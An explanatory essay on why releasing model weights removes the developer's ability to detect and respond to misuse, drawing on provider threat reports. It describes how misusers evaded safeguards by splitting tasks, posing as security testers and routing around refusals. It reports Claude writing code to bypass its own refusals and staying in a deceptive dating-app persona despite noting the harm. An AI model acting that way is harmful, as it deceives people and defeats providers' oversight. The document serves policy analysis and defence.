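# Why releasing a model's weights removes detection and response as a defence against misuse

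## Hosted models, downloadable weights and the argument about misuse

Open-weight release means publishing the weights of a trained AI model, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface. Researchers and companies have argued over this choice since at least 2019, and much of the argument concerns misuse. A common claim is that a developer that publishes weights can no longer detect or respond to abuse of its model, so the only remaining protections are those built into the weights.

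### What weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the output is good. A large model has billions of weights, and everything it has learned, from French grammar to how to write a database query, is stored in their values.

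*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's weights from its architecture (the plan of its layers and connections) and its inference code (the program that runs it). The architecture and weights are enough in practice to run the model, because programmers can easily write their own inference code.

A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other large file, and the cost of running them is somewhere in between. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the processors for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, at $200,000 or more. People can also rent such machines, and a small version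 of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model runs on a personal computer.

### From closed to open

Users can reach a hosted model only through its developer's servers, whereas anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explained the difference by describing a model as both a tool and information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect. Hosting lets people use the tool, within limits the developer sets, without giving them the file.

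*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted through an app, hosted through an API (an interface to which other programs send requests), downloadable, and fully open, which means that training data and code come with the weights. Hardly any prominent model is fully open. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so "open-weight" is the more accurate name. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights are enough to run the model.

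A developer can limit hosted access to selected users. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its top model with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. If one of them misuses the model, Anthropic can close its account.

In a gated download, the developer vets applicants and then sends them the weights. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model, and the weights leaked onto the public internet a week later, as Seger and colleagues recount. Solaiman called gating unreliable for downloadable models because the developer cannot fully check whether recipients pass the files on, though she granted that it still creates some barrier. In a staged release, the developer opens access in steps, for example hosted access first and weights later, so that it can learn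 from the earlier step. Stability AI tried that order in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened and, like Meta, the company could not regain control of its model.

### Prevention, detection and response

A gang might pose as a bank's security department to trick customers into moving their savings. A language model can supply the gang with text messages in several languages, a telephone script, and quick, plausible answers for customers who hesitate.

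Prevention means stopping a harmful request from succeeding, either by training the model to refuse or by using a filter on the server to block the answer. Fraud is hard to prevent this way because real banks also send messages about unusual account activity, so a single request to write one doesn't reveal that it comes from a fraud gang.

Detection means finding misuse in records of how people use the model. For example, someone might use one account to request four hundred versions of the same bank warning, then ask how to calm a customer who wants to ring the branch. An analyst who can see all these requests has far more evidence of misuse than a filter that checks one message. Response is what the company does next, such as closing the accounts, warning the bank, correcting the safeguard that let the requests through, or withdrawing the model.

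Detection and response therefore catch misuse that is visible only as a pattern across messages, and they let a company launch with imperfect safeguards and fix them later. If the gang instead runs a downloaded model on its own machines, its copy includes the safeguards built into the weights, such as trained refusal, but not the filter on the developer's server. The developer also receives no record of the four hundred messages.

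### The argument in five steps

1. Detection and response need a party that sees the use of the model and can withdraw access.
2. Downloading removes the developer from that position.
3. Nobody can recall the copies.
4. What remains to the developer is what it put into the weights before release.
5. Anyone deciding on a release must therefore judge it on that alone.

Few people dispute that the developer of a hosted model can monitor what users do, block those who break the rules, and retract a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane based his case for hosting on this. The claim that released weights cannot be recalled is nearly as secure. Platforms such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, can delete a model from their pages. Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody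 saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but people misusing the old one have every reason to keep it.

Steps 2 and 4 are where people disagree.

Step 2 overlooks other companies that may still be able to detect and respond to misuse after the weights are released. Solaiman and colleagues observe that the expense of setting up hardware often leads users to rent machines or use companies that run the model for them. Such companies can keep logs and close accounts, just as the developer of a hosted model can. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as moving the capacity for oversight from the developer to downstream parties. It also lists the developer's loss of visibility first among the risks of misuse. This admission is notable because one of the two organisations behind the framework,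 the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes strong open-weight models itself.

Once a model's weights are released, oversight may pass to whoever hosts the copy or disappear entirely, depending on where the misuser runs it. An offender who expects a host to watch can run the model privately, where monitoring is weak or impossible. Running the largest models this way takes a lot of hardware and skill, and Tse and colleagues expect the danger from them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A gang that needs only a small model does not face this barrier.

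Some users would count the developer's inability to see their requests as a benefit. A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company can run an open-weight model in its own building, so that nobody outside reads its requests. Bengio and colleagues list this control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights. But the developer also can't see the requests of a criminal gang that runs the model on its own computers.

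Step 4 may be too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough. It may be too pessimistic because developers keep some defences that don't depend on controlling the weights. They can attach licences that forbid harmful uses, report harmful modified copies to the platforms that host them, and decide when to make their next release based on what happened to the last. Banks also continue to check for unusual transfers, whoever wrote the text message. Seger and colleagues considered licences a weak defence, because breaches are hard to trace once a model is public and a licence will not deter somebody who plans serious harm.

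It may also overstate how much protection the developer still has after release, because a person who has the weights can weaken or remove the safeguards in them. In 2023 Seger and colleagues wrote that no method reliably prevented this. Researchers have since worked on safeguards that resist tampering, and major developers have begun to adopt them, but Bengio and colleagues still list how well they work in practice as a key evidence gap. The remaining protection could be strong or close to none, and it may well vary between models.

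Both doubts also apply to step 5, which covers only the defences that a developer may count on when it estimates misuse. Misuse is only part of a release decision, which also has to cover what the model adds to tools people already have (its marginal risk) and the benefits of open weights for research, competition and countries without their own laboratories.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

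In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It first published only the smallest of four versions, for fear of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media, and released the others in stages later that year. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, presented the staged release as a way to gain time to use findings from a smaller model before deciding on a larger one. Four outside research groups also studied the model, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

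OpenAI could do little about misuse in the meantime. Without logs of what people did with the published versions, it watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found talk of misuse but very little sign of anyone acting on it. OpenAI acknowledged that state-backed groups are much harder to observe, so these findings were reassuring only about amateurs. Had serious misuse appeared, it planned to alert those affected and reconsider the timing of further releases, but it could not withdraw the versions already out. Delaying releases could also achieve only so much, because students outside the company had replicated GPT-2 and one group had published a similar model.

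Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, classed GPT-2 as selective disclosure: OpenAI had chosen which files to share but could not control how people used them. He argued more generally that when a technology has both good and bad uses, no amount of disclosure allows only the good ones. He gave the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot prone to offensive replies, which its makers published without the last piece of code for producing text. People got no use out of it unless they found a substitute for the missing code, which gave them full use of the model.

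His alternative, structured access, was to host the model and control how people interact with it, as OpenAI had begun to do with GPT-3. He expected the objection that this concentrates power in AI companies. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that handing everyone a copy lets each person use the technology freely but gives them no say over how others use it. This is a good answer about collective control, but it does less for a researcher or small country that does not want to depend on one company's permission, and the outside rule-setting was still a proposal.

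In 2023, Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first, because release is irreversible, developers lose oversight of the model, and built-in safeguards are weak. They accepted that open release had so far done substantial net good and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, but they worried about the next generation. They recommended that any assessment before release cover what people could modify the model to do, and that developers look for other ways to get the same benefits, such as giving outside researchers and auditors deeper access.

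### Who publishes strong weights in late 2026

The strongest models are still hosted. Mozilla reproduces an index of 1 September 2026 in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Open models usually trail closed ones by some months. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in November, and TecAdmin lists them all as available only through an API.

Most of the companies that publish weights just below that level are Chinese. Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek, hold most of the places in Hugging Face's list of popular open models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a news report on the platform's autumn review. Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivatives. But Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max, another November release, only as a hosted model.

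American firms have been returning to open-weight releases. OpenAI published two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open weights since GPT-2. For the first seven months of 2026, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large as the main original American models with more than 100 billion weights; most American releases of that size adapted Chinese models. According to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), Amazon has since unveiled its first open-weight model, and Nvidia plans to extend its range.

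Strong models account for very few downloads. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. But download counts understate how widely large models are used, because a hosting company can serve thousands of customers from one copy.

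## How a provider finds misuse of a hosted model and acts on it

The companies that run the strongest hosted models employ people to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes one such team. The team detects suspicious use of the company's Claude models, investigates what the users were doing and, if possible, identifies them. It then bans their accounts, improves the safeguards, and shares what it has learned with governments and other companies. Sign-up checks and automatic filters come before these steps.

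The early steps are fast and need little data, whereas the later ones need records of many conversations and can take days or weeks.

### Checks at sign-up

A provider can first stop a misuser before that person has sent the model anything. It then has only what the customer supplies, such as a name, a payment card and an IP address that suggests a country. Anthropic turns away people in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. According to TechRadar, it announced in April 2026 that it would also ask some users for a passport or driving licence, at first for a few uses. It does not accept photocopies or digital IDs, and an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the document and a selfie.

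Resellers get past such checks by opening accounts in bulk under false identities and selling access to them. They appear in many of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Other offenders steal an API key, the code that lets a paying customer's software reach the model. A French-speaking activist used stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, and an identity check on the owners would have found nothing wrong.

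### Filters on single requests

When a request arrives, software called a classifier checks it, and often the model's answer too, for signs of a forbidden subject. The classifier needs only the text of that exchange, and it can block the answer before the user sees it. The model's training to refuse such requests also takes effect at this stage.

Filters act quickly enough to prevent harm outright, but they work less well when someone splits a project into harmless-looking parts. One Iranian operator used free accounts to build spying software aimed at people in Iran. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator spread the work over small sessions.

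Sometimes no part looks harmful. A Chinese app studio told customers of its more than 20 dating apps that they were talking to real people, but Claude played many of the matches. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, so a filter that checked one conversation at a time could not detect that the studio was deceiving its customers for money. In a few conversations, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character.

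### Stored records and links between accounts

A provider has to keep records and compare them to uncover a scheme like the one involving dating apps. Anthropic's support page *Covered Models* gives this as the reason for keeping prompts and answers from the company's most capable models for at least 30 days. Automated systems check the stored text for harmful content, and the company keeps anything that is part of a safety investigation for longer.

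With these records, analysts can link accounts that seem unrelated. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when a large group of users was trying to extract the hidden reasoning of its models, apparently to help train a rival model. The activity began on 1 July and stayed at a low volume for three weeks. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests of the same kind from more than 4,000 users. It then searched for similar prompts, found a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had shut it down by 28 July, about four days after the campaign became large, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

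A provider can also link users by where they log in from. Anthropic found that one reseller used the same relay computers as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Other leads come from intelligence partners and public sources.

### Investigation, bans and warnings

Software can flag an account, but in serious cases a person has to work out what the activity means. Investigators read the conversations, look for other accounts that belong to the same people and try to identify those people. This takes days or more and requires all the provider's records of conversations, account details and logins. For example, Anthropic traced nine accounts to a small Russian team that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work, so nothing in their conversations pointed to weapons.

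A ban takes effect as soon as the provider imposes it. Anthropic used automated safeguards and investigations to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A provider can also try to stop the same people from signing up again. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts and blocked new registrations when it acted against a fraud operation in Poipet, Cambodia.

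Misuse can continue for some time before a provider bans the account. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. In one case, they used a single stolen access code to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

To warn a victim, the provider must know who the victim is. Its records may identify the victim, since attackers often name their targets when they ask a model for help. A warning that arrives days after a three-hour break-in is too late to prevent the theft, but it can still help the victim lock the intruders out, change its passwords and tell its own customers.

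Sharing findings with other companies matters when each has seen only part of an operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies to its human staff, and an image model for profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps had got through store review.

Improving the safeguards usually takes longer than banning an account, because the provider has to use the findings of a case to build a better filter and then test it. But once the new filter is running on the servers, it applies to everyone who uses the model, including a banned user who returns under another name. Anthropic, for example, launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development based on its weapons investigations.

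### GTG-1002, a campaign already under way

In 2025 Anthropic took nearly all these steps in a single case, though only after the attacks had started. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

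The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it.

Anthropic's systems flagged the operation's sustained activity in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the group made several requests a second. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. By the time Anthropic published its account in November, it had improved its cyber classifiers and was prototyping a system for earlier detection.

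Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked unnoticed. Detection came too late to keep the group out of the organisations it had already breached. It helped the other targets more, because the group lost its accounts and those targets could be warned. Other defenders can also study the group's methods, because MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, has added the campaign to its public database.

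GTG-1002 and the users who tried to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning attracted attention by working on a large scale. A provider has much less to notice when a misuser sends only a few requests a day. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer may leave no pattern at all, so the provider has to rely on prevention in that case.

### Five biological cases

Biological research is hard to police because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or to a weapon. Anthropic reports five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It does not claim that they meant harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, it withheld their names and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims.

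In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. This is gain-of-function research, which changes an organism's genes to give it new or stronger properties. It can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians but placed the work at a military institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate, although the classifier had already blocked every related exchange.

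The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models, including Claude, from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Many of the scientists were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform disguised its users' location, and its developers had set up a competitor's model to answer sensitive questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. With the classifier alone, Anthropic would have refused the grant request and learned nothing about the platform.

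In the other cases, much depended on which model the scientist used and how the scientist described the work. A researcher studying how dangerous bird-flu viruses adapt to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work, so all of it took place on two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less valuable than a stronger model's would have been. Prevention limited the harm for weeks, until Anthropic detected the activity and banned the researcher.

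One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour for a project on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The project examined genes that let the virus escape the immune system, and knowledge of such genes can help researchers either weaken a virus or strengthen it. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days.

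Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins. One built a catalogue of venom molecules and software for improving them, to find painkillers and other drugs. The other redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. The classifiers hardly interfered, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these projects dealt with new compounds that might become medicines. Anthropic banned both accounts in May for breaking its rules on supported countries. Those rules gave it a clear reason to act without deciding whether the science was harmful.

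Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial, and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. Such a search depends on stored records and information about who the users are, since many of the individual requests would look like normal laboratory work. The count doesn't measure how common biological misuse is, because it includes ordinary science and covers only users whom Anthropic could connect with these institutions.

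Anthropic concludes that classifiers cannot be the only protection in biology, because they can't reliably detect a scientist's intent. It wants to offer the strongest biological capabilities through trusted-user programmes that verify people and their institutions, combined with stored records. This may well catch more misuse, but legitimate scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve may have no way to apply.

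### Misusers who come back

The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days of the bans. Anthropic reports that within weeks the operator was developing the platform using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists also kept accessing Claude through partner services that retained none of their data.

The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. In tests before launch, the software failed if it sent Claude a question that Claude would normally refuse. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce needless refusals. Meanwhile the research went on, and Claude helped to edit written results that emphasised how changes to the virus made it lose functions. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the scientists had gone beyond a funding proposal.

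The bans delayed a determined operator by only a few days. Continued monitoring was more useful because it let Anthropic see how the platform had adapted and how far the research had advanced. But neither could stop another model from answering the questions. Anthropic does not identify the permissive models, which could have been open-weight or hosted, so the case is not evidence against open weights in particular. It does show that a ban's value depends on what else the banned person can use.

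A ban also can't undo work a model has already done. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but had evidence that the group already had a simulation toolkit that worked offline and without Claude. A Chinese researcher who was building software for electronic warfare used Claude alongside another model that ran on an internal network. Anthropic could close the researcher's account, but had no control over the other model.

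### Conversations that the provider does not keep

Some business customers use hosted models under zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. This protects confidential data, but it also removes the history that analysts need to connect one request with another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually.

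The chikungunya platform exploited this gap by sending its users' requests through a zero-retention service, but its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service. If they hadn't, investigators would have had far less to read.

Anthropic's main response is not to offer zero retention for its most capable models by default. It makes a temporary exception for eligible companies using the Fable models, generally only for their own internal business applications. Its classifiers and other enforcement systems still apply to their requests. The exception is meant to last until each company has introduced a new monitoring system. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes this system, which stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

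OpenAI began testing a different system with early customers in August 2026. It looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal, but not the prompts or answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If it works well, it could give customers privacy without limiting detection to single requests. But a human investigator can learn less from a signal than from the conversation, especially in a field like biology where the purpose of the work is unclear.

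### Misuse that nobody counts

Nobody outside these companies can tell what share of misuse they catch. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, but there is no count of the offenders it missed. The September report covers what Anthropic calls its most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical. Anthropic's investigators also see only how their own company's models are used, and often only one part of a larger project.

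The report's figures on the strongest models are hard to interpret for the same reason. Only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's capabilities, involved Claude Fable or Mythos. Strong safeguards and restricted access may explain this. Misusers may also have had little time to turn to these models, since Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026, or they may have hidden their activity better.

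A misuser's own conversations can be misleading evidence too. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation that ran a fake think-tank in Latin America. The operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their successes, but OpenAI could not confirm all of their claims. They had also asked the model to find events they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI also acted against an Iranian operation that had placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under false names. The articles had appeared over about fifteen months, so detection was slow even though the operators' work was public.

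Anthropic and OpenAI both sell hosted access, so they have a commercial interest in reporting successful investigations that make it look safer. Even so, Anthropic's report includes embarrassing details, such as the operator's quick return and Claude's help in building a way round its own refusals. These details make the individual cases more credible, but they don't show how much misuse there is in total. A better estimate would require outsiders to stage realistic misuse without warning the provider's investigators, then record how much the investigators noticed and how long it took.

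## What happens to each control once the weights are downloaded

Tse and colleagues' framework supplements a more general one. For models of moderate risk, the general framework relies on identity checks, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All of these require the developer to control users' access to the model, but people who have the weights can run it without going through the developer.

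The table shows what happens to eight controls. "Lost" means nobody can apply the control to copies that people have already downloaded. "Optional for the user" means the control works only if the person running the model wants it to. "Available only to another party" means the developer can no longer apply the control but someone else might, such as a company that runs the model for customers.

| Control | After download | What remains of it |
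|---|---|---|
| Logs | Available only to another party | A hosting company can record its customers' requests. Someone who runs the model privately need not keep any records. |
| Classifiers | Optional for the user | The developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but the user decides whether to run it. |
| Rate limits | Available only to another party | A hosting company can cap the number of requests. On a private machine, only the hardware limits the pace. |
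| Bans | Available only to another party | A hosting company can close an account, but the customer can run the same weights elsewhere. |
| Corrections | Optional for the user | The developer can publish a better version, but the old one keeps working. |
| Withdrawal | Lost | The developer can take down its own download page. Existing copies still work, and people can pass them on. |
| Warnings to victims | Available only to another party | Anyone who discovers the attack in some other way can warn the victim. |
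| Learning from incidents | Available only to another party | Victims, police and researchers may find out what happened and may tell the developer. |

### Optional filters and controls in other hands

A classifier is separate software that runs alongside the model, so the weights work just as well without it. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have nonetheless released companion models that screen requests and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as valuable but trivial for a user to disable. They still help when the user has no wish to cause harm. For example, a firm that builds a homework helper for children will want the filter on. Tse and colleagues also expect filters to prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated misusers.

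Seger and colleagues pointed out that leaving out a filter is much easier than teaching a model new dangerous skills, which takes suitable training data, computing power and expertise. Someone who only needs what the model can already do can therefore avoid the developer's filter with almost no effort. They also noted that access to the weights can help someone get past the safeguards of unmodified copies. If the developer also offers the model as a hosted service, publishing the weights could weaken its controls there too.

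Defenders sometimes benefit from running a model without the developer's filter. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face investigated and tried to reverse-engineer the attack, the safeguards on leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A provider can exempt verified defenders from such blocks, but a company in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply for an exemption.

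Whoever runs the downloaded model decides whether to keep logs. A hospital that runs a model in its own building can record what its staff ask and investigate an employee who misuses it. Detection then works about as well as it would on a hosted model, except that the hospital does the detecting. A criminal gang has no such reason to keep records. If it keeps some for convenience, investigators will normally see them only after seizing the machine.

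Bans are also less effective when the weights are public, even against someone who relies on a hosting company. Someone banned from Claude has to return under a new identity or switch to a different model, whereas someone banned by a company that hosts an open-weight model can use the same model through a competitor or on a private machine, and every prompt that worked before will still work. The developer's licence may forbid the use, but it does not cut off access. Meta's licence prohibited military uses, yet its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce.

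Anthropic could notify organisations that GTG-1002 was attacking because the group's requests went through Anthropic's servers. If the group had used a private copy of the model, the names of the targets would have stayed on the group's own machines. The organisations would then have had to notice the intruders themselves or hear about them from a security firm or the authorities.

The developer of an open-weight model can still learn from incidents elsewhere. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted models, examining modified copies that people have published, and joining shared warning systems. Anthropic's reports, for example, describe tactics that would also work with an open-weight model. But such reports cover people who chose a hosted model, and those who chose a private copy to avoid being watched may behave differently.

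### A faulty update and a model that nobody can recall

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version for all ChatGPT users, who did not have to do anything.

Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI published four months later. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If it had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published corrected weights and urged everyone to switch. Each business using the model would have had to hear about the fault, then download, test and install the new version. Anyone who had built a derivative would have had to redo their changes on the corrected weights. Tse and colleagues observe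 that such a fix works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it, and nothing guarantees that they will.

GPT-4o's fault hurt the people who used the model, so most of them would probably have welcomed a correction. Corrections do less against misuse because the flaw is useful to the misuser. If a released model gives unusually good help with bank fraud, honest businesses may well install a corrected version, but the gangs committing the fraud will keep the old one.

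Tse and colleagues advise developers to suspend a release if the model crosses one of their red lines, such as a dangerous level of help with biological weapons. If the developer discovers this only after release, the only measures left in their framework are ones that others must take, because the developer cannot undo the release.

Waiting to release a model's weights keeps a developer's options open, because it can release them later but can't take them back. This matters most while the developer is unsure what the model can do. Irreversibility makes a mistaken release worse, though no more likely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats irreversibility as the reason every step before release matters more for open weights. However, while a developer waits, researchers and businesses have to go without the model.

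Some users value the permanence of downloaded weights. A hospital that has tested an open-weight model can keep using that exact version for years, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change it or shut it down. The same permanence means that the developer cannot take the model away from a fraud gang.

### Abilities that grow after release

People may learn to get more out of a released model even without changing its weights. They find better ways to phrase instructions and write software that lets the model search the web, run programs and check its own work. They can also change the weights by training the model further on examples of a task. A model that seemed harmless in pre-release tests may therefore become useful to criminals a year or two later.

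Computing power can have a similar effect. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better with more time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, notes that this makes it much easier to scale up improvements after training. A person who can't retrain a model may still be able to let it work for an hour instead of a minute.

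Casper and colleagues use "capability overhang" to mean abilities that a model has but standard tests do not reveal. They cite research in which a little further training, together with longer reasoning, raised a model's performance significantly above what its developer had advertised. They add that these overhangs are poorly understood in open-weight models, so nobody knows how large a safety margin developers should allow.

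Better search tools could also undo some of the protection from leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when researchers gave it a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. But answering from a supplied text is easier than planning a real project, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how well a large model without the knowledge would do on complex tasks.

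Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that others could do with it, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that these tests may have underestimated the model's maximum abilities. The training sets were limited in size and variety because experts have to collect such data carefully. The paper adds that someone might gain more by training the model on the kind of documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Now that the weights are public, anyone can take as long as they like to improve on OpenAI's attempts.

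Hosted models can become more capable in the same ways, but when a provider learns of a new technique, it can test the model again, tighten its filters, limit how long the model may work on a request, or withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights can account for future techniques only before the release.

This growth has limits. A small model may never match a much larger one, however cleverly people use it, and an old model matters less once a stronger one is just as easy to get. The new techniques also help legitimate users. If a better method lets an old model find more software flaws, for instance, the programmers who maintain the software can use the same method to find and fix them.

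### Misuse that the developer cannot see

Providers of hosted models see failed attempts at misuse as well as successful ones. In the case of the Iranian spyware operator, Anthropic could study both the requests that Claude refused and those it complied with. Failed attempts show what people are trying to do before they succeed. When someone runs a private copy of a model, the developer can't see these attempts.

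*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report by Rao, Keller and colleagues for the American standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025, which more than 250 people attended. One attendee called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Another complained that efforts to track AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage. An attendee also said that many organisations do not check whether people have adapted models to make child sexual abuse material or for other forbidden purposes.

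These remarks come from anonymous participants and the hosts' notes. They show what practitioners find difficult, but not how much misuse goes unnoticed. Some of the difficulties also affect hosted models. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers do not know how people use a model inside another company's product unless that company monitors its customers and shares what it learns. However, the developer of a hosted model still has the requests on its own servers, even if it knows little about the people who sent them.

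Without logs, investigators may not be able to tell which model produced a fraudulent message, or whether a model produced it at all. A provider can add a hidden statistical mark to the text or images that its servers generate. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run a model locally can leave out such marks. Developers can try to build the marks into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can make current marks undetectable. If investigators trace the output to an open-weight model, it may come from a derivative that several people in different countries have altered, which can make it hard to work out who introduced the harmful behaviour.

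Few developers report trying to trace their models. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of techniques for tracking copies or identifying their origin. Some developers may use such techniques without mentioning them.

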